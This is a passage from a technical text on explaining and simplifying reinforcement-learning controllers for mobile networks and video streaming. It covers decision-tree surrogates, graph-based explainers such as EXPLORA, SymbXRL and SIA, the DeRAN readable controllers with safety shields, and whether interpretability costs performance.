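The tree chose the same bitrate as Pensieve only 84.3% of the time. The 0.6% figure shows that the tree streams video about as well as Pensieve, but not that it decides in the same way. The gap between agreement and performance can be much larger. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple model agreed with its agent on 82.9% of choices in one Atari game but scored poorly. In another game, a tree with 54.7% agreement outscored the agent it imitated.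 An engineer who uses a tree as an explanation should check how often it agrees with the agent, preferably at the leaf that covers the decision in question.

The top two layers of Pensieve's decision tree split on the previous bitrate, which existing streaming algorithms did not treat as the main consideration. Meng and colleagues therefore connected that input directly to the neural network's output layer and retrained the network. The new version had 5.1% higher quality of experience on the test data and matched the old version's quality 23 hours sooner. Both designs can represent the same policies, so the change made a good policy easier to find.

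Like earlier researchers, Meng and colleagues also noticed that Pensieve rarely chose 1,200 or 2,850 kbps. On a steady 3,000 kbps link, where 2,850 is the best choice, Pensieve picked it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. Counting the actions in a log would be enough to find this fault, but the tree made it easier to repair. Meng and colleagues added more examples of the two rarely chosen bitrates to the tree's training data, and the new tree outperformed Pensieve by about 1% on average.

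### What a tree leaves out

Meng and colleagues show only the top four layers of a tree with 200 leaves, which contains 199 tests. They needed 2,000 leaves for an agent that schedules traffic in data centres. Saulières reports that in other work, too, deeper trees perform more like the agent but are harder to interpret. A prompt in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which deals with trees for video streaming, lists few layers and intuitive features among the qualities that make a tree easy to understand.

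Trees also replace gradual changes with sudden ones. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a tree to an agent that balances a pole by applying a smoothly varying force. The tree could apply only a few fixed levels of force and switched rapidly between them. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) blame such hard splits for the poor results of a Metis tree in a live slicing test.

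A path through a decision tree can combine several KPIs, such as an empty low-latency buffer and a growing broadband buffer. But each test usually examines only one input, so a comparison between two inputs, such as whether the bitrate is higher than the download speed, has to be approximated with many separate thresholds.

### Critical links in a routing system

A decision tree is a poor way to describe a system that makes decisions for a whole network at once. Meng and colleagues used another method for RouteNet, a neural network that predicts delays and, in the version they tested, helps choose a route for every pair of sender and receiver. RouteNet isn't a reinforcement learning agent, but an operator can still ask which parts of its plan matter.

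The method represents the plan as a hypergraph, in which one edge can join many points. Each link in the network is a point, and each route is an edge that joins all the links it uses. The matrix $I$ has a 1 wherever route $e$ uses link $v$. Metis searches for a second matrix $W$, called a mask, that weakens as many of these connections as possible without changing the routing decisions much:

$$\min_W\; D(Y_W, Y_I) + \lambda_1 \sum_{v,e} W_{ev} + \lambda_2 H(W), \qquad 0 \le W_{ev} \le I_{ev}$$

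$D$ measures how much the decisions $Y_W$ with the mask differ from the original decisions $Y_I$. The second term penalises keeping many connections. The third, the entropy $H$, penalises mask values near 0.5, so that most connections end up clearly important or clearly unimportant. A mask value of 0.5 adds 0.69 to $H$, while 0.99 adds only 0.06.

In one example, traffic from node 6 to node 9 could go first through node 7 or node 4. The link from 6 to 7 had the highest mask value, 0.886, and the route through it was the shortest. Another high value marked the point where a route avoided a congested link. In both cases, the mask shows where the important choice was, but a person still has to compare the routes to find the reason for it.

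The masks can help an operator who has to move traffic off a route. A low mask value at a point on the route suggests that a good alternative leaves the route there. Meng and colleagues checked this on 750 pairs of alternative routes. In 72% of the pairs, the alternative at the point with the lower value had the lower delay, and another 19% very nearly fit this pattern. The search took 80 seconds on average, which is acceptable for routes that change slowly.

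### EXPLORA: a graph of actions and what followed them

Metis works best for an agent like Pensieve, which makes one choice from inputs that people understand. The slicing agent isn't like this, and Fiandrino and colleagues couldn't predict its actions well with decision trees. They therefore built EXPLORA to describe what follows each action, which an operator can observe regardless of how the agent processes its input.

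Earlier researchers had summarised agents as graphs. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups states in which the agent behaves similarly and draws arrows for the moves between groups. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a graph that stores the probability of each action in a state and the probability of each state that may follow. In EXPLORA's graph, each point, or node, is an action and stores the KPIs measured after it, and each arrow leads to the agent's next action.

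Fiandrino and colleagues illustrate this with three steps of the high-throughput agent:

1. The agent assigns 36, 3 and 11 blocks, with waterfilling for broadband and proportional fair for the other two slices. EXPLORA creates a node and, 250 milliseconds later, stores every user's bitrate, packets sent and buffer size.
2. The agent keeps the split but changes all three rules. This is a new action, so EXPLORA adds a node and an arrow leading to it.
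3. The agent returns to its first action. EXPLORA adds the new measurements to the first node.

As the agent runs, each node builds up a distribution of KPIs. An engineer can look up what usually followed a split of 36, 8 and 6 to roughly estimate the expected result, without changing the agent.

However, a node combines data from every time the agent took that action. Suppose the low-latency buffer was empty after each of 90 quiet steps and held 100 kilobytes after each of 10 busy ones. The average of 10 kilobytes describes neither situation. The full distribution would show two clusters, but not what the network was like before each. EXPLORA also stores each KPI's distribution separately, so the engineer can't tell whether the highest broadband bitrates and the fullest low-latency buffers occurred together.

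To summarise the graph, EXPLORA sorts the moves between actions into four classes: same blocks, same scheduling rules, both different, or no change. A small decision tree then shows which KPI changes accompany each class. For the high-throughput agent, moves with the same blocks kept the bitrate steady and changed the other KPIs little. Moves with the same scheduling rules were accompanied by lower bitrates and fewer packets.

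The class with the same scheduling rules includes both the cut in the incident and a move that would give the six blocks back. To understand the cut, an engineer therefore has to look at individual nodes, some of which may have only a few measurements.

Fiandrino and colleagues interpret the classes as purposes. For example, they say the agent uses moves with the same scheduling rules "to reduce the throughput". The graph shows only that these moves and lower throughput occurred together. Arriving traffic also changes the KPIs, which is how Fiandrino and colleagues explain some outliers in the low-latency agent's results.

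### SymbXRL: words in place of numbers

EXPLORA's graph grows whenever the agent tries a new action, and its nodes are still lists of numbers. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) replaces the numbers with short logical statements. For each KPI in each slice, it averages the ten measurements, checks whether the average has risen, fallen or stayed constant, and finds which quarter of past values it falls into. The statement inc(buffer, Q4) means that the buffer has grown and is now in the highest quarter of past values. The part of the statement that describes the change, here inc, is called the predicate.

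SymbXRL describes actions in a similar way. Duttagupta and colleagues give two versions of the categories for blocks, but their results fit the one with five categories of ten blocks each. With these categories, SymbXRL would describe both a cut from 12 blocks to 6 and a trivial cut from 10 to 9 as a decrease from the second category to the first. It would describe a cut from 9 to 1 only as a decrease within the lowest category, although that cut would take almost all of the slice's capacity. Duttagupta and colleagues acknowledge that such rounding can lose detail, but argue that a clear goal for the explanation limits the loss.

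They report that SymbXRL needs 180 nodes for the slicing agent, compared with 31,752 for EXPLORA. The second figure is the number of ways to divide 50 blocks with at least one for each slice, multiplied by the 27 combinations of scheduling rules:

$$\binom{49}{2} \times 3^3 = 1{,}176 \times 27 = 31{,}752$$

SymbXRL multiplies the numbers of slices, predicates, block categories and scheduling rules. The values it lists give 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 135, not 180.

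The comparison is also uneven because EXPLORA's figure counts actions that set all three slices together, while SymbXRL's counts statements about one slice at a time. With 45 possible statements for each slice, three slices would have 91,125 combinations, although many could never occur. Most of the reduction therefore comes from describing the slices separately, which hides how blocks move between them. For example, a decrease for the low-latency slice looks the same whether broadband or machine-type traffic gained the blocks. EXPLORA also creates nodes only for actions the agent has taken, so its real graphs have far fewer than 31,752 nodes.

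SymbXRL's statements showed that the high-throughput slicing agent kept broadband in the same high block category in 93% of cases and adapted mainly by changing scheduling rules. The low-latency agent varied its allocations more, but kept the low-latency buffer only slightly emptier than the high-throughput agent did. Duttagupta and colleagues conclude that changing the reward weights alone is not enough to tune an agent. An operator who hopes to prevent another incident by raising the weight of the low-latency slice should first test whether this works.

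They also compared two agents that schedule seven users of a massive MIMO base station, which uses many antennas to serve several users at once. Serving users from different groups together can cause interference. The first agent, trained with the DQN algorithm, scheduled as many users as possible from one group 58% of the time, and after doing so it did the same again with a probability of 90%. The second, trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), moved between scheduling few and many users.

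Duttagupta and colleagues see this as evidence that the steadier policy was more efficient for that group. The graph counts actions, so it supports only the description of the two habits. SAC also rewards an agent for keeping some randomness, so its varied behaviour is partly by design.

### SIA: separating the present from the forecast

Some agents receive forecasts as well as measurements. Such an agent may lower the video bitrate because the download speed is low now, or because it is high but forecast to drop. SymbXRL's statements can't distinguish these two cases. *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a third part to each statement for the forecast trend.

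In their worked example, throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 megabits per second (Mbps). The relative change is (15.7 − 12.3) / 12.3 = 27.6%, above the 5% threshold, so the predicate is "inc". The 60th percentile of past values is 13.8 Mbps and the 80th is 18.2 Mbps, so 15.7 Mbps counts as "High", the fourth of five categories.

The forecasts for the next four steps are 14.9, 13.2, 11.8 and 9.7 Mbps. SIA fits a straight line to them, and the slope is

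$$\frac{(-1.5)(14.9) + (-0.5)(13.2) + (0.5)(11.8) + (1.5)(9.7)}{(-1.5)^2 + (-0.5)^2 + (0.5)^2 + (1.5)^2} = \frac{-8.5}{5} = -1.70$$

Jabbari and colleagues print the slope as −1.68 Mbps per step, a small error that doesn't affect the result. They place the slope at the 23rd percentile of past slopes, and SIA labels any slope below the 40th percentile "Dropping". The full statement is inc(tput, High, Dropping), which means that throughput has risen to a high level but is forecast to fall.

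These labels describe a value relative to its own history, which can mislead. If most past forecasts rose steeply, a forecast that rises slowly could count as "Dropping". After a week of congestion, a poor bitrate could count as "High". The test for change also divides by the previous value, so it needs a special rule when that value is zero, as it was for the low-latency buffer in the incident. An engineer should be able to see the original numbers beside every label.

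### What separate graphs can't show

SIA builds one knowledge graph for each KPI. A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes and labelled connections. Here the nodes are statements about the KPI, and the connections are the agent's actions, with counts and average rewards. Each statement combines one of three predicates, one of five levels and one of three trends, so a graph has at most 45 nodes. The slicing agent's nine KPIs would need at most 405 nodes in separate graphs, while a single graph of all their combinations could need $45^9$, or about 760 trillion.

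The price is that SIA can't represent how KPIs act together. Consider two invented agents, each observed for 1,000 steps, 250 in each situation:

| Situation | Cuts by agent A | Cuts by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-latency buffer empty and broadband buffer growing | 200 | 150 |
| Only the low-latency buffer empty | 0 | 50 |
| Only the broadband buffer growing | 0 | 50 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |

Both agents make cuts at 40% of the steps where the low-latency buffer is empty and at 10% of the other steps. The rates are the same for the broadband buffer. Separate graphs for the two buffers would therefore show the same cut rates for both agents, although agent A never responds to one signal alone and agent B does.

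Rules that combine KPIs can identify such conditions. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) found that Pensieve chose bitrates 53.1% higher than the best available policy did during long periods of very low bandwidth. One of its rules limits the bitrate to 300 kbps when recent speeds are near the minimum, the latest delay is extreme and the next segments are large, so no single KPI can trigger it. *CausalXRL* (2026) instead builds one causal graph across all the features it extracts, but its tests used four standard reinforcement learning benchmarks.

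### The influence score

SIA also explains single decisions, using counts it has already stored. For each KPI $k$ in its present state $s_k$, SIA looks up how often the agent took each action in the past, which gives the probabilities $P_k$. It averages these over all KPIs to get a baseline $P_\emptyset$. The influence score is

$$IS_k = D_{KL}(P_k \,\|\, P_\emptyset) \times \delta(a_t, a_k^*)$$

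The first factor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the KPI's probabilities differ from the baseline. The second is close to 1 when the agent's action $a_t$ is near $a_k^*$, the most common action for that KPI state, and falls towards 0 as the distance between the two actions grows.

Here is a case with two KPIs, two actions and invented probabilities. The baseline probability of a cut is 0.40.

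| KPI state | Probability of a cut | Divergence | Second factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-latency buffer empty | 0.60 | 0.081 | 1 | 0.081 |
| Machine-type bitrate steady | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.012 |

The machine-type bitrate differs from the baseline slightly more than the empty buffer does, but it usually goes with keeping the blocks. The agent cut blocks, so the second factor lowers the bitrate's score and the empty buffer ranks first.

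If every KPI state gives a cut the same probability, say 0.9, the baseline is also 0.9 and every score is zero. SIA would then report no influence at steps where every KPI state indicated a likely cut. The score is also based on past associations, since SIA never changes a KPI reading to see whether the action changes. A KPI that the agent ignores can therefore score highly because it moves together with one that the agent uses.

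The score's main advantage is speed. An explanation took 0.65 milliseconds on average, compared with 141 for SHAP and 159 for LIME on the same task. If an agent acts every half second, SHAP would also be fast enough to explain each decision before the next one, so SIA's speed matters more when one controller has to explain many agents or cells at once.

Jabbari and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME blend present and future because they average importance over all the entries in a time series. Whether they blend the two depends on how the engineer groups the inputs. If past measurements and forecasts form separate groups, SHAP can give each its own score.

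### Two faults that SIA helped to find

The first fault was in a version of Pensieve that receives bandwidth forecasts. Jabbari and colleagues measured the mutual information between each input and the agent's actions, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the action. Among the bandwidth inputs, the forecasts one and two steps ahead had the highest mutual information with the actions. For throughput, which had no forecasts, the peak had moved to the measurement from two steps earlier.

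Both inputs were lists of eight values, but the sixth value was a forecast in one list and an old measurement in the other. Jabbari and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned which positions to use without learning which time each one stood for. They redesigned the agent so that all related inputs had the same layout of seven past values, one current value and four forecasts. Compared with the original agent without forecasts, the redesigned agent had a 9% higher average bitrate and a 3.4% higher reward. The earlier forecasting agent had improved average bitrate by 1.8% and reward by 1.7%.

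The new layout may not explain the whole improvement, because the redesign also added forecasts of throughput and delay and used a different forecasting model. The smaller gain in reward measures quality better, since the reward also counts stalls and changes in picture quality.

The second fault was in the reward of a massive MIMO scheduler. Half of that reward came from a fairness index calculated from all the data each user had received so far:

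$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

If two users have each received 10 megabytes, sending one of them another 10 lowers the index from 1 to 0.9. If both have received 1,000 megabytes, sending one of them another 10 leaves the index above 0.9999, so after a while the agent's actions barely change the index. Several groups of users were present at 17% of steps. SIA's graph showed that in 72% of these cases, the agent diverted resources from the group with the best signal and caused interference.

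The graph also showed an average reward of 0.73 when that group got everything and 0.80 when it got 85%. Those averages come from different situations, so they don't prove that 85% would have been better at the same steps. The fairness formula is stronger evidence of the fault, because anyone can check it without the graph.

### Replacing the agent's actions

EXPLORA, SymbXRL and SIA can also use their records to replace an action before it reaches the base station. They mostly do this to get a better result, whereas a shield replaces an action that would break a stated constraint.

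| System | Agent | Where the replacement comes from | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLORA | Slicing | Actions that have followed the previous action before | Bitrate up 4% at the median and 10% in the tail |
| SymbXRL | Massive MIMO scheduling | Actions taken in similar past states | Median total reward up 11.76% |
| SIA | Slicing | Past actions for the same present state and forecast | Total reward up 25.7% |
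| SIA | Massive MIMO scheduling | The same | Total reward up 12.0% |

The rows for EXPLORA and SIA use different measures. In a direct comparison on the slicing agent's reward, Jabbari and colleagues measured a 1.8% gain for EXPLORA. Metis improved the scheduler's reward by only about 0.1%, both in their test and in one by Duttagupta and colleagues.

EXPLORA intervenes when an action's expected reward compares unfavourably with the recent average, and its operator chooses the goal. One strategy favours a higher reward and another a higher bitrate. A third, meant for the low-latency agent, selects actions with a lower expected reward, and it reduced the largest buffer sizes. This is strange, because a smaller buffer should raise that agent's reward. The lost reward would have to come from the other slices, so an operator who wants a smaller buffer would do better to select actions for buffer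 size directly.

SymbXRL picks the past action with the highest immediate reward. This can work badly when an action's harmful effects come later. For example, taking blocks from the low-latency slice might raise the reward for one step but fill the buffer over the next ten. The agent's training was supposed to take such delayed effects into account.

SymbXRL can also enforce an instruction. Duttagupta and colleagues banned one user from the schedule for about 500 steps. The total reward fell quickly when they removed that user from each action, but rose when they chose past actions that had left the user out. An operator could use the same approach to require at least 12 blocks for the factory, provided the agent had assigned that many in similar conditions before.

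SIA achieves a larger gain on the slicing agent, but its separate graphs create a risk. SIA checks the forecast KPIs one after another and stops when it finds a sufficiently better action. If it checks the broadband bitrate first, it may give broadband more blocks without consulting the graph for the low-latency buffer. It also values the agent's own action at zero if that action has no recorded reward in the current state, which can favour familiar actions over new ones.

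Another problem with the forecasts is that bitrate and buffer size depend on how many blocks a slice has, yet Jabbari and colleagues treat both as exogenous for the slicing agent. They define exogenous KPIs as those that change regardless of what the agent does. A forecast made while the low-latency slice has 12 blocks may be wrong as soon as SIA replaces the action with one that gives that slice six.

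Replacing an agent's actions can also help engineers look for weaknesses. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules from an agent, mirrors them to apply to the opposite situation, and enforces the mirrored rules. If the reward rises, the agent was handling that situation badly. But a higher reward doesn't show that the original explanation was true, since replacing an action can raise the reward even when the explanation for it is wrong.

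All three systems also need records before they can offer good replacements. Jabbari and colleagues suggest filling SIA's graphs from old logs first. They found that using fewer than three categories for a KPI made explanations too general, while using more than seven made the graphs slow to fill.

### Finding the rule behind the cuts

None of the four systems is ideal for an engineer who wants to know when the slicing agent cuts the low-latency slice to six blocks or fewer. Metis approximates the whole policy, EXPLORA combines all the situations in which an action occurred, and SymbXRL and SIA would describe each relevant KPI separately.

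A smaller surrogate would probably work better. The engineer can label each step in the decision log "cut" or "no cut" and fit a decision tree with three or four layers to the original KPIs. This avoids the compressed numbers and the thousands of possible actions that made the slicing agent hard to imitate. The tree can also show conditions that depend on two KPIs at once.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this tree. At two decisions a second, a week has about 1.2 million steps, so a tree that always predicts "no cut" would be right 99.98% of the time without explaining any of the cuts. The engineer should include cuts in the training data more often than they occur, as Meng and colleagues did with Pensieve's missing bitrates, then test the tree on a different week and count the cuts it misses and the cuts it wrongly predicts.

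## Replacing the neural network with readable rules

Even a good tree of this kind will get some cuts wrong, because it only imitates the neural network that makes the decisions. An operator can avoid this by putting a readable program in control. The program needs no separate explanation, because engineers can read the actual rule that moved the blocks. But it may run the communication network less well than the neural network would, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

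*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu et al., May 2026) presents DeRAN, a system that fits a readable controller, the student, to the recorded decisions of a trained neural agent, the teacher. The student works with a few concepts that experts have named, rather than the raw KPIs that a Metis tree tests.

### Concepts, formulas and rules

For each concept, experts specify a name, the phones or cells it covers and the KPIs it depends on. The slicing controller has four: broadband demand, low-latency stress, slice load and channel quality. Low-latency stress, for example, depends on signal quality and delay. A small neural network computes the value of each concept $k$, between 0 and 1:

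$$c_k = \rho_k\Big(\sum_{g} h_k(s_{g,k})\Big)$$

Here $s_{g,k}$ holds the listed KPIs of phone $g$. The first part of the network, $h_k$, processes one phone at a time, and $\rho_k$ turns the sum of the outputs into the concept's value. Because the outputs are summed, the network can handle a changing number of phones.

Training adjusts these networks until a weighted sum of the concepts closely reproduces the teacher's outputs, without using correct stress values as targets. A "stress" value that fell as delay rose would work just as well, because its weight in the sum could be negative. Lu and colleagues therefore check the concepts afterwards with integrated gradients. They report that each concept responds only to its listed KPIs, but the design guarantees this. The direction of each response is more informative. Better signal quality lowers stress, while a second input, which the paper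 lists as a delay but calls an error rate in the check, raises it. An operator would have to resolve such inconsistencies before relying on a concept's name.

For continuous actions, such as each slice's share of the blocks, a search program builds formulas from the concepts using arithmetic, logarithms and exponentials. It keeps the one that best matches the teacher and discards any that are too complicated. One formula for the low-latency slice was

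$$z = 1.74\,c_{\text{stress}} + 1.26\,c_{\text{stress}}^2 + 0.62\,c_{\text{stress}}\,c_{\text{load}} - 0.74\,c_{\text{quality}}$$

With load and quality at 0.5, increasing stress from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the slice's score from 0.97 to 2.50. An engineer can use the same arithmetic to find how much more stress would have protected the slice.

Reading the formulas can also reveal design faults. None of the four concepts measures demand from machine-type traffic. A surge in that traffic can affect the machine-type slice's score only through slice load, which lowers it. Slice load lowers the broadband score by more, so the machine-type slice may still gain blocks, but an operator would want to test this before relying on it.

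For discrete actions, such as whether to hand a phone over to another cell, DeRAN learns if-then rules. During training, each condition has a confidence between 0 and 1. Take the rule "if the target cell has a strong signal and a low load, hand over". If the confidence is 0.9 for the strong signal and 0.2 for the low load, the rule's value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it supports a handover only weakly. This value is the rule's contribution to the handover's score before weighting, not the probability of a handover. DeRAN multiplies the confidences instead of using a logical "and" because training needs a value that changes smoothly. Multiplication also weakens rules with many conditions, so three conditions at 0.8 give only 0.51.

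After training, DeRAN drops the weak rules and turns the rest into yes-or-no tests. One resulting program was:

1. Switch if the target's signal score exceeds the current cell's by more than 0.12 and the target's load is below 0.47.
2. Otherwise, switch if the current signal is below 0.32 and the target's is above 0.58.
3. Otherwise, switch if service degradation is above 0.50, the target's signal is above 0.63 and its load is below 0.42.
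4. Otherwise, stay.

Rule 2 doesn't check the target's load, so it can send a phone to a full cell. Rule 3 doesn't compare the two cells. If both have strong signals and little traffic, and service is poor for some other reason, a phone could switch back and forth at every step. Lu and colleagues report that their rules occasionally cause such back-and-forth handovers under extreme load. An engineer could fix rule 3 without retraining anything by also requiring the target to have the stronger signal.

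### Shields, and what to log when one changes an action

Formulas that imitate the teacher might still produce an impermissible action, such as assigning more blocks than the cell has. DeRAN therefore passes each action through a two-stage shield. The first stage applies fixed rules, such as rescaling the shares or moving a value back within its limits.

The second stage handles risks that depend on what happens next, such as growing delays. A small neural network estimates the risk that the action will lead to a service violation. If the risk exceeds a threshold, DeRAN searches a bank of past actions that turned out well and repeats the one whose concept values were closest to the current ones. The formulas and rules don't explain these replacements. The search also has no maximum distance, so in an unfamiliar situation the closest past case may be very different.

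*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three ways a shield can handle an unsafe action: replacing it with a safe one, projecting it onto the nearest safe action, or masking it, which removes it before the agent chooses. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the shield identifies unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield uses a formal statement of the constraint and a simplified model of the environment, and blocks an action only if a violation could follow in that model. *SafeSlice* (2025), which is designed for Open RAN slicing, uses a trained model to predict how much an action would harm each slice, so a wrong prediction can let a harmful action through. In the simulations of *Safe RAN control* (2021), a shield reduced the number of unsafe states from 994 to 639 but did not eliminate them.

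Suppose a shield had reserved at least ten blocks for the low-latency slice in the incident. The agent proposes 36, 8 and 6 blocks. The nearest permitted split, measured by straight-line distance, is 34, 6 and 10, which takes two blocks from machine-type traffic. If that slice then performs poorly, no analysis of the agent will show why it lost the blocks, because the shield's distance measure caused the loss.

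Masking can also mislead by raising the probabilities of the actions that remain. Suppose the agent gives the cut a probability of 0.46 and keeping the blocks 0.41. If the shield removes only the cut, the probability of keeping the blocks rises to 0.41 / (1 − 0.46) = 0.76. A log that records only the 0.76 would not show that the agent had favoured the cut.

For these reasons, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging both the proposed and the executed action, and training value estimates on the consequences of the executed one. Otherwise, an agent that proposed six blocks could learn from good results that six were enough, when the slice actually had ten. The same text's checklist for experiments also asks researchers to report the constraints, how they define a violation and how the system recovers. The decision log already keeps both actions, but for a shield like DeRAN's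 its record of overrides needs more detail (the examples are invented):

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | 36, 8 and 6 blocks |
| Constraint broken, and by how much | Low-latency minimum of 10, short by 4 |
| Action after the fixed rules | 34, 6 and 10 blocks |
| Risk estimate and threshold | 0.72, with a threshold of 0.60 |
| Past action reused | Its time, its concept values and their distance from the present ones |
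| Executed action | 30, 8 and 12 blocks |
| Recovery | 14 steps until the shield stopped changing actions |
| Versions | Labels for the shield's rules, risk network and bank of actions |

### DeRAN on a live testbed

Lu and colleagues tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G testbed with several cells and 14 smartphones. Each student controller made a decision every 500 milliseconds, in five runs of 10,000 steps (about 83 minutes each). DeRAN earned 78% of the neural agent's total reward on slicing and 87% on handovers. The table shows median rewards and each controller's size. Size is counted in symbols for formulas and rules, and in nodes or similar units for trees and graphs.

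| Controller | Slicing reward | Slicing size | Handover reward | Handover size | Median handover delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural agent | 0.75 | – | 0.76 | – | 80 ms |
| DeRAN | 0.65 | 56 | 0.70 | 26 | 50 ms |
| SymbXRL | 0.55 | 206 | 0.55 | 152 | 150 ms |
| Metis | 0.38 | 532 | 0.45 | 103 | 350 ms |

Much of DeRAN's lead on slicing comes from its shield. Removing both stages of the shield cut its reward from 78% to 62% of the neural agent's and raised the rate of missed throughput targets from 3.6% to 17.6%. The 78% corresponds to a mean reward of 0.71, so 62% would be about 0.56, below SymbXRL's mean of 0.65. Lu and colleagues don't mention a shield for SymbXRL or Metis. DeRAN's formulas are much shorter than SymbXRL's graph, but without the shield they may not control the network any better.

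With its shield, DeRAN missed fewer throughput targets than the neural agent (3.6% compared with 7.4%) and fewer delay targets (0.6% compared with 1.5%), so its lower reward doesn't necessarily mean worse service. The slicing reward also favours using fewer blocks, so DeRAN probably lost reward mainly by using more of them. The handover reward can't be above zero because it consists only of penalties for low throughput and delay. The reported values are positive, so they must be on a different scale, and the 87% depends on that scale.

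When a neural network replaced DeRAN's slicing formulas but used the same four concepts, the reward rose to 87% of the teacher's. Reducing the KPIs to four concepts therefore lowered the reward by about 13 percentage points, and using short formulas lowered it by another 9. For handovers, the rules did as well as a neural network with the same concepts. Without the concepts, rewards fell to 58% for slicing and 54% for handovers.

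DeRAN's short rules therefore depend on concepts that neural networks still compute, and the sizes in the table exclude those networks. An engineer can see that the low-latency slice lost blocks because stress fell to 0.1, but has to examine a neural network to find out why it fell. This is easier than examining the original agent because each network receives only a few KPIs. For a single phone, the engineer can plot stress against signal quality and delay.

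### Self-explaining networks

Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, keep the neural network but restrict how it calculates its output. Each action $a$ gets the score

$$f_a(x) = \sum_i \theta_{a,i}(x)\,x_i + b_a$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $\theta_{a,i}$ its weight and $b_a$ a fixed preference for the action. In an ordinary weighted sum the weights are constant. Here a neural network with three layers of 256 neurons recalculates them for every input, so the controller can behave differently in different situations. The contributions $\theta_{a,i}(x)\,x_i$ and the fixed preference add up exactly to the score.

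Many sets of weights can produce the same score, so an exact sum alone proves little. With inputs of 2 and 3, a score of 6 could be 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 or 0 × 2 + 2 × 3. The weights are informative only if they stay nearly constant when the inputs change slightly, so training penalises weights that change too quickly.

An input of zero also contributes zero, whatever its weight. In the incident, the ten zero readings from the low-latency buffer could therefore seem irrelevant, even if they had caused the neural network to raise the weights on the broadband readings. Rescaling the inputs so that an empty buffer gives a nonzero reading would avoid this problem.

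Nowosadko and colleagues tested the design in a simulation with three phones and three base stations. Each phone observes 13 numbers, including signal quality and base station load, and can connect to or disconnect from a base station. Over 15 episodes, the self-explaining network without the fixed preference had a mean return of 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary neural network and 1.428 for the best heuristic. With the fixed preference, its mean return was 1.780. The standard deviations were at least 0.2, so the differences between the neural networks are negligible. Rewards fell as the penalty for unstable weights increased, and developers have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error.

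The problem was small, and its 13 inputs already had clear meanings. Nowosadko and colleagues also acknowledge that the network computing the weights remains opaque. Their design shows how much each input added to a score, but not why the input had that weight.

Another option is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which combines learned curves that each take one input, so an engineer can plot them. *inRAN* (2026) uses several of these networks for slicing and reports meeting its service constraint 92.67% of the time on a testbed.

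### Does readability cost performance?

A chart in Guo's 2019 review presents performance and explainability as a trade-off, based on the 14 wireless systems that Guo rated for explainability. The performance results behind it don't fit on one scale because they come from different tasks and use different units. They include a gain of more than 15 decibels in signal detection, a 5% higher data rate in channel access and a 50% improvement in overhead for the decision tree. Guo also notes that deep learning does poorly on simple problems.

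In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth". Rudin criticises a chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for having no data behind it and no units on its axes. When the data have meaningful features, Rudin argues, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance significantly.

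Rudin's examples are mostly predictions, whereas a network controller's mistakes affect its own later inputs. For one kind of control problem, however, *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that a small decision tree can represent an optimal policy. For a maze with $k$ obstacles in $d$ dimensions, the tree has depth $O(\log k + 2^d)$, and each test uses a weighted sum of the inputs. The $2^d$ term is 4 in two dimensions but about $10^{27}$ with 90 inputs, so a bound of this kind would be useless for the slicing agent.

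Broader evidence also suggests that the number of inputs matters. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 simpler policies to neural agents for control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. They measured readability by running time and program size, without human readers. The type of policy that best balanced performance and readability varied by task. It was a tree in Pong and a small neural network in a moon-landing task. None of the policies solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs. Among task properties, the number of inputs best predicted how readable a good policy could be. This may be why DeRAN did so much worse without its concepts.

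Metis provides the best evidence from networking that a controller can be simplified with little loss of performance. Meng and colleagues measured a loss of at most 0.6% for Pensieve and under 2% for a data-centre traffic scheduler. The neural agents' improvements over older methods had been much larger, at 14% and up to 48%. The scheduler's tree also made decisions 26.8 times faster than the neural network, which took 62 milliseconds. The tree could therefore schedule medium-sized transfers individually as well, which improved average performance by 1.5% and 4.4% on two sets of traffic.

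However, these trees had 200 and 2,000 leaves, while DeRAN's slicing formulas fit on three lines and lost 22% of the reward. The tasks differ, so these results don't measure the trade-off between length and reward, but they suggest that the loss depends on how short the program has to be. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) studies this by pruning a tree in steps and measuring the reward at each one. An operator could do the same and choose the smallest tree that performs well enough.

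Neural agents can also lose their advantage when conditions change. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) compares video-streaming controllers on nine sets of real network data. On the five sets that resembled the training data, three neural agents had average quality-of-experience scores of about 1.57 to 1.58, compared with 1.37 for RobustMPC, a controller designed by engineers. But across all nine sets, RobustMPC scored 1.66 and the best neural agent scored 1.45.

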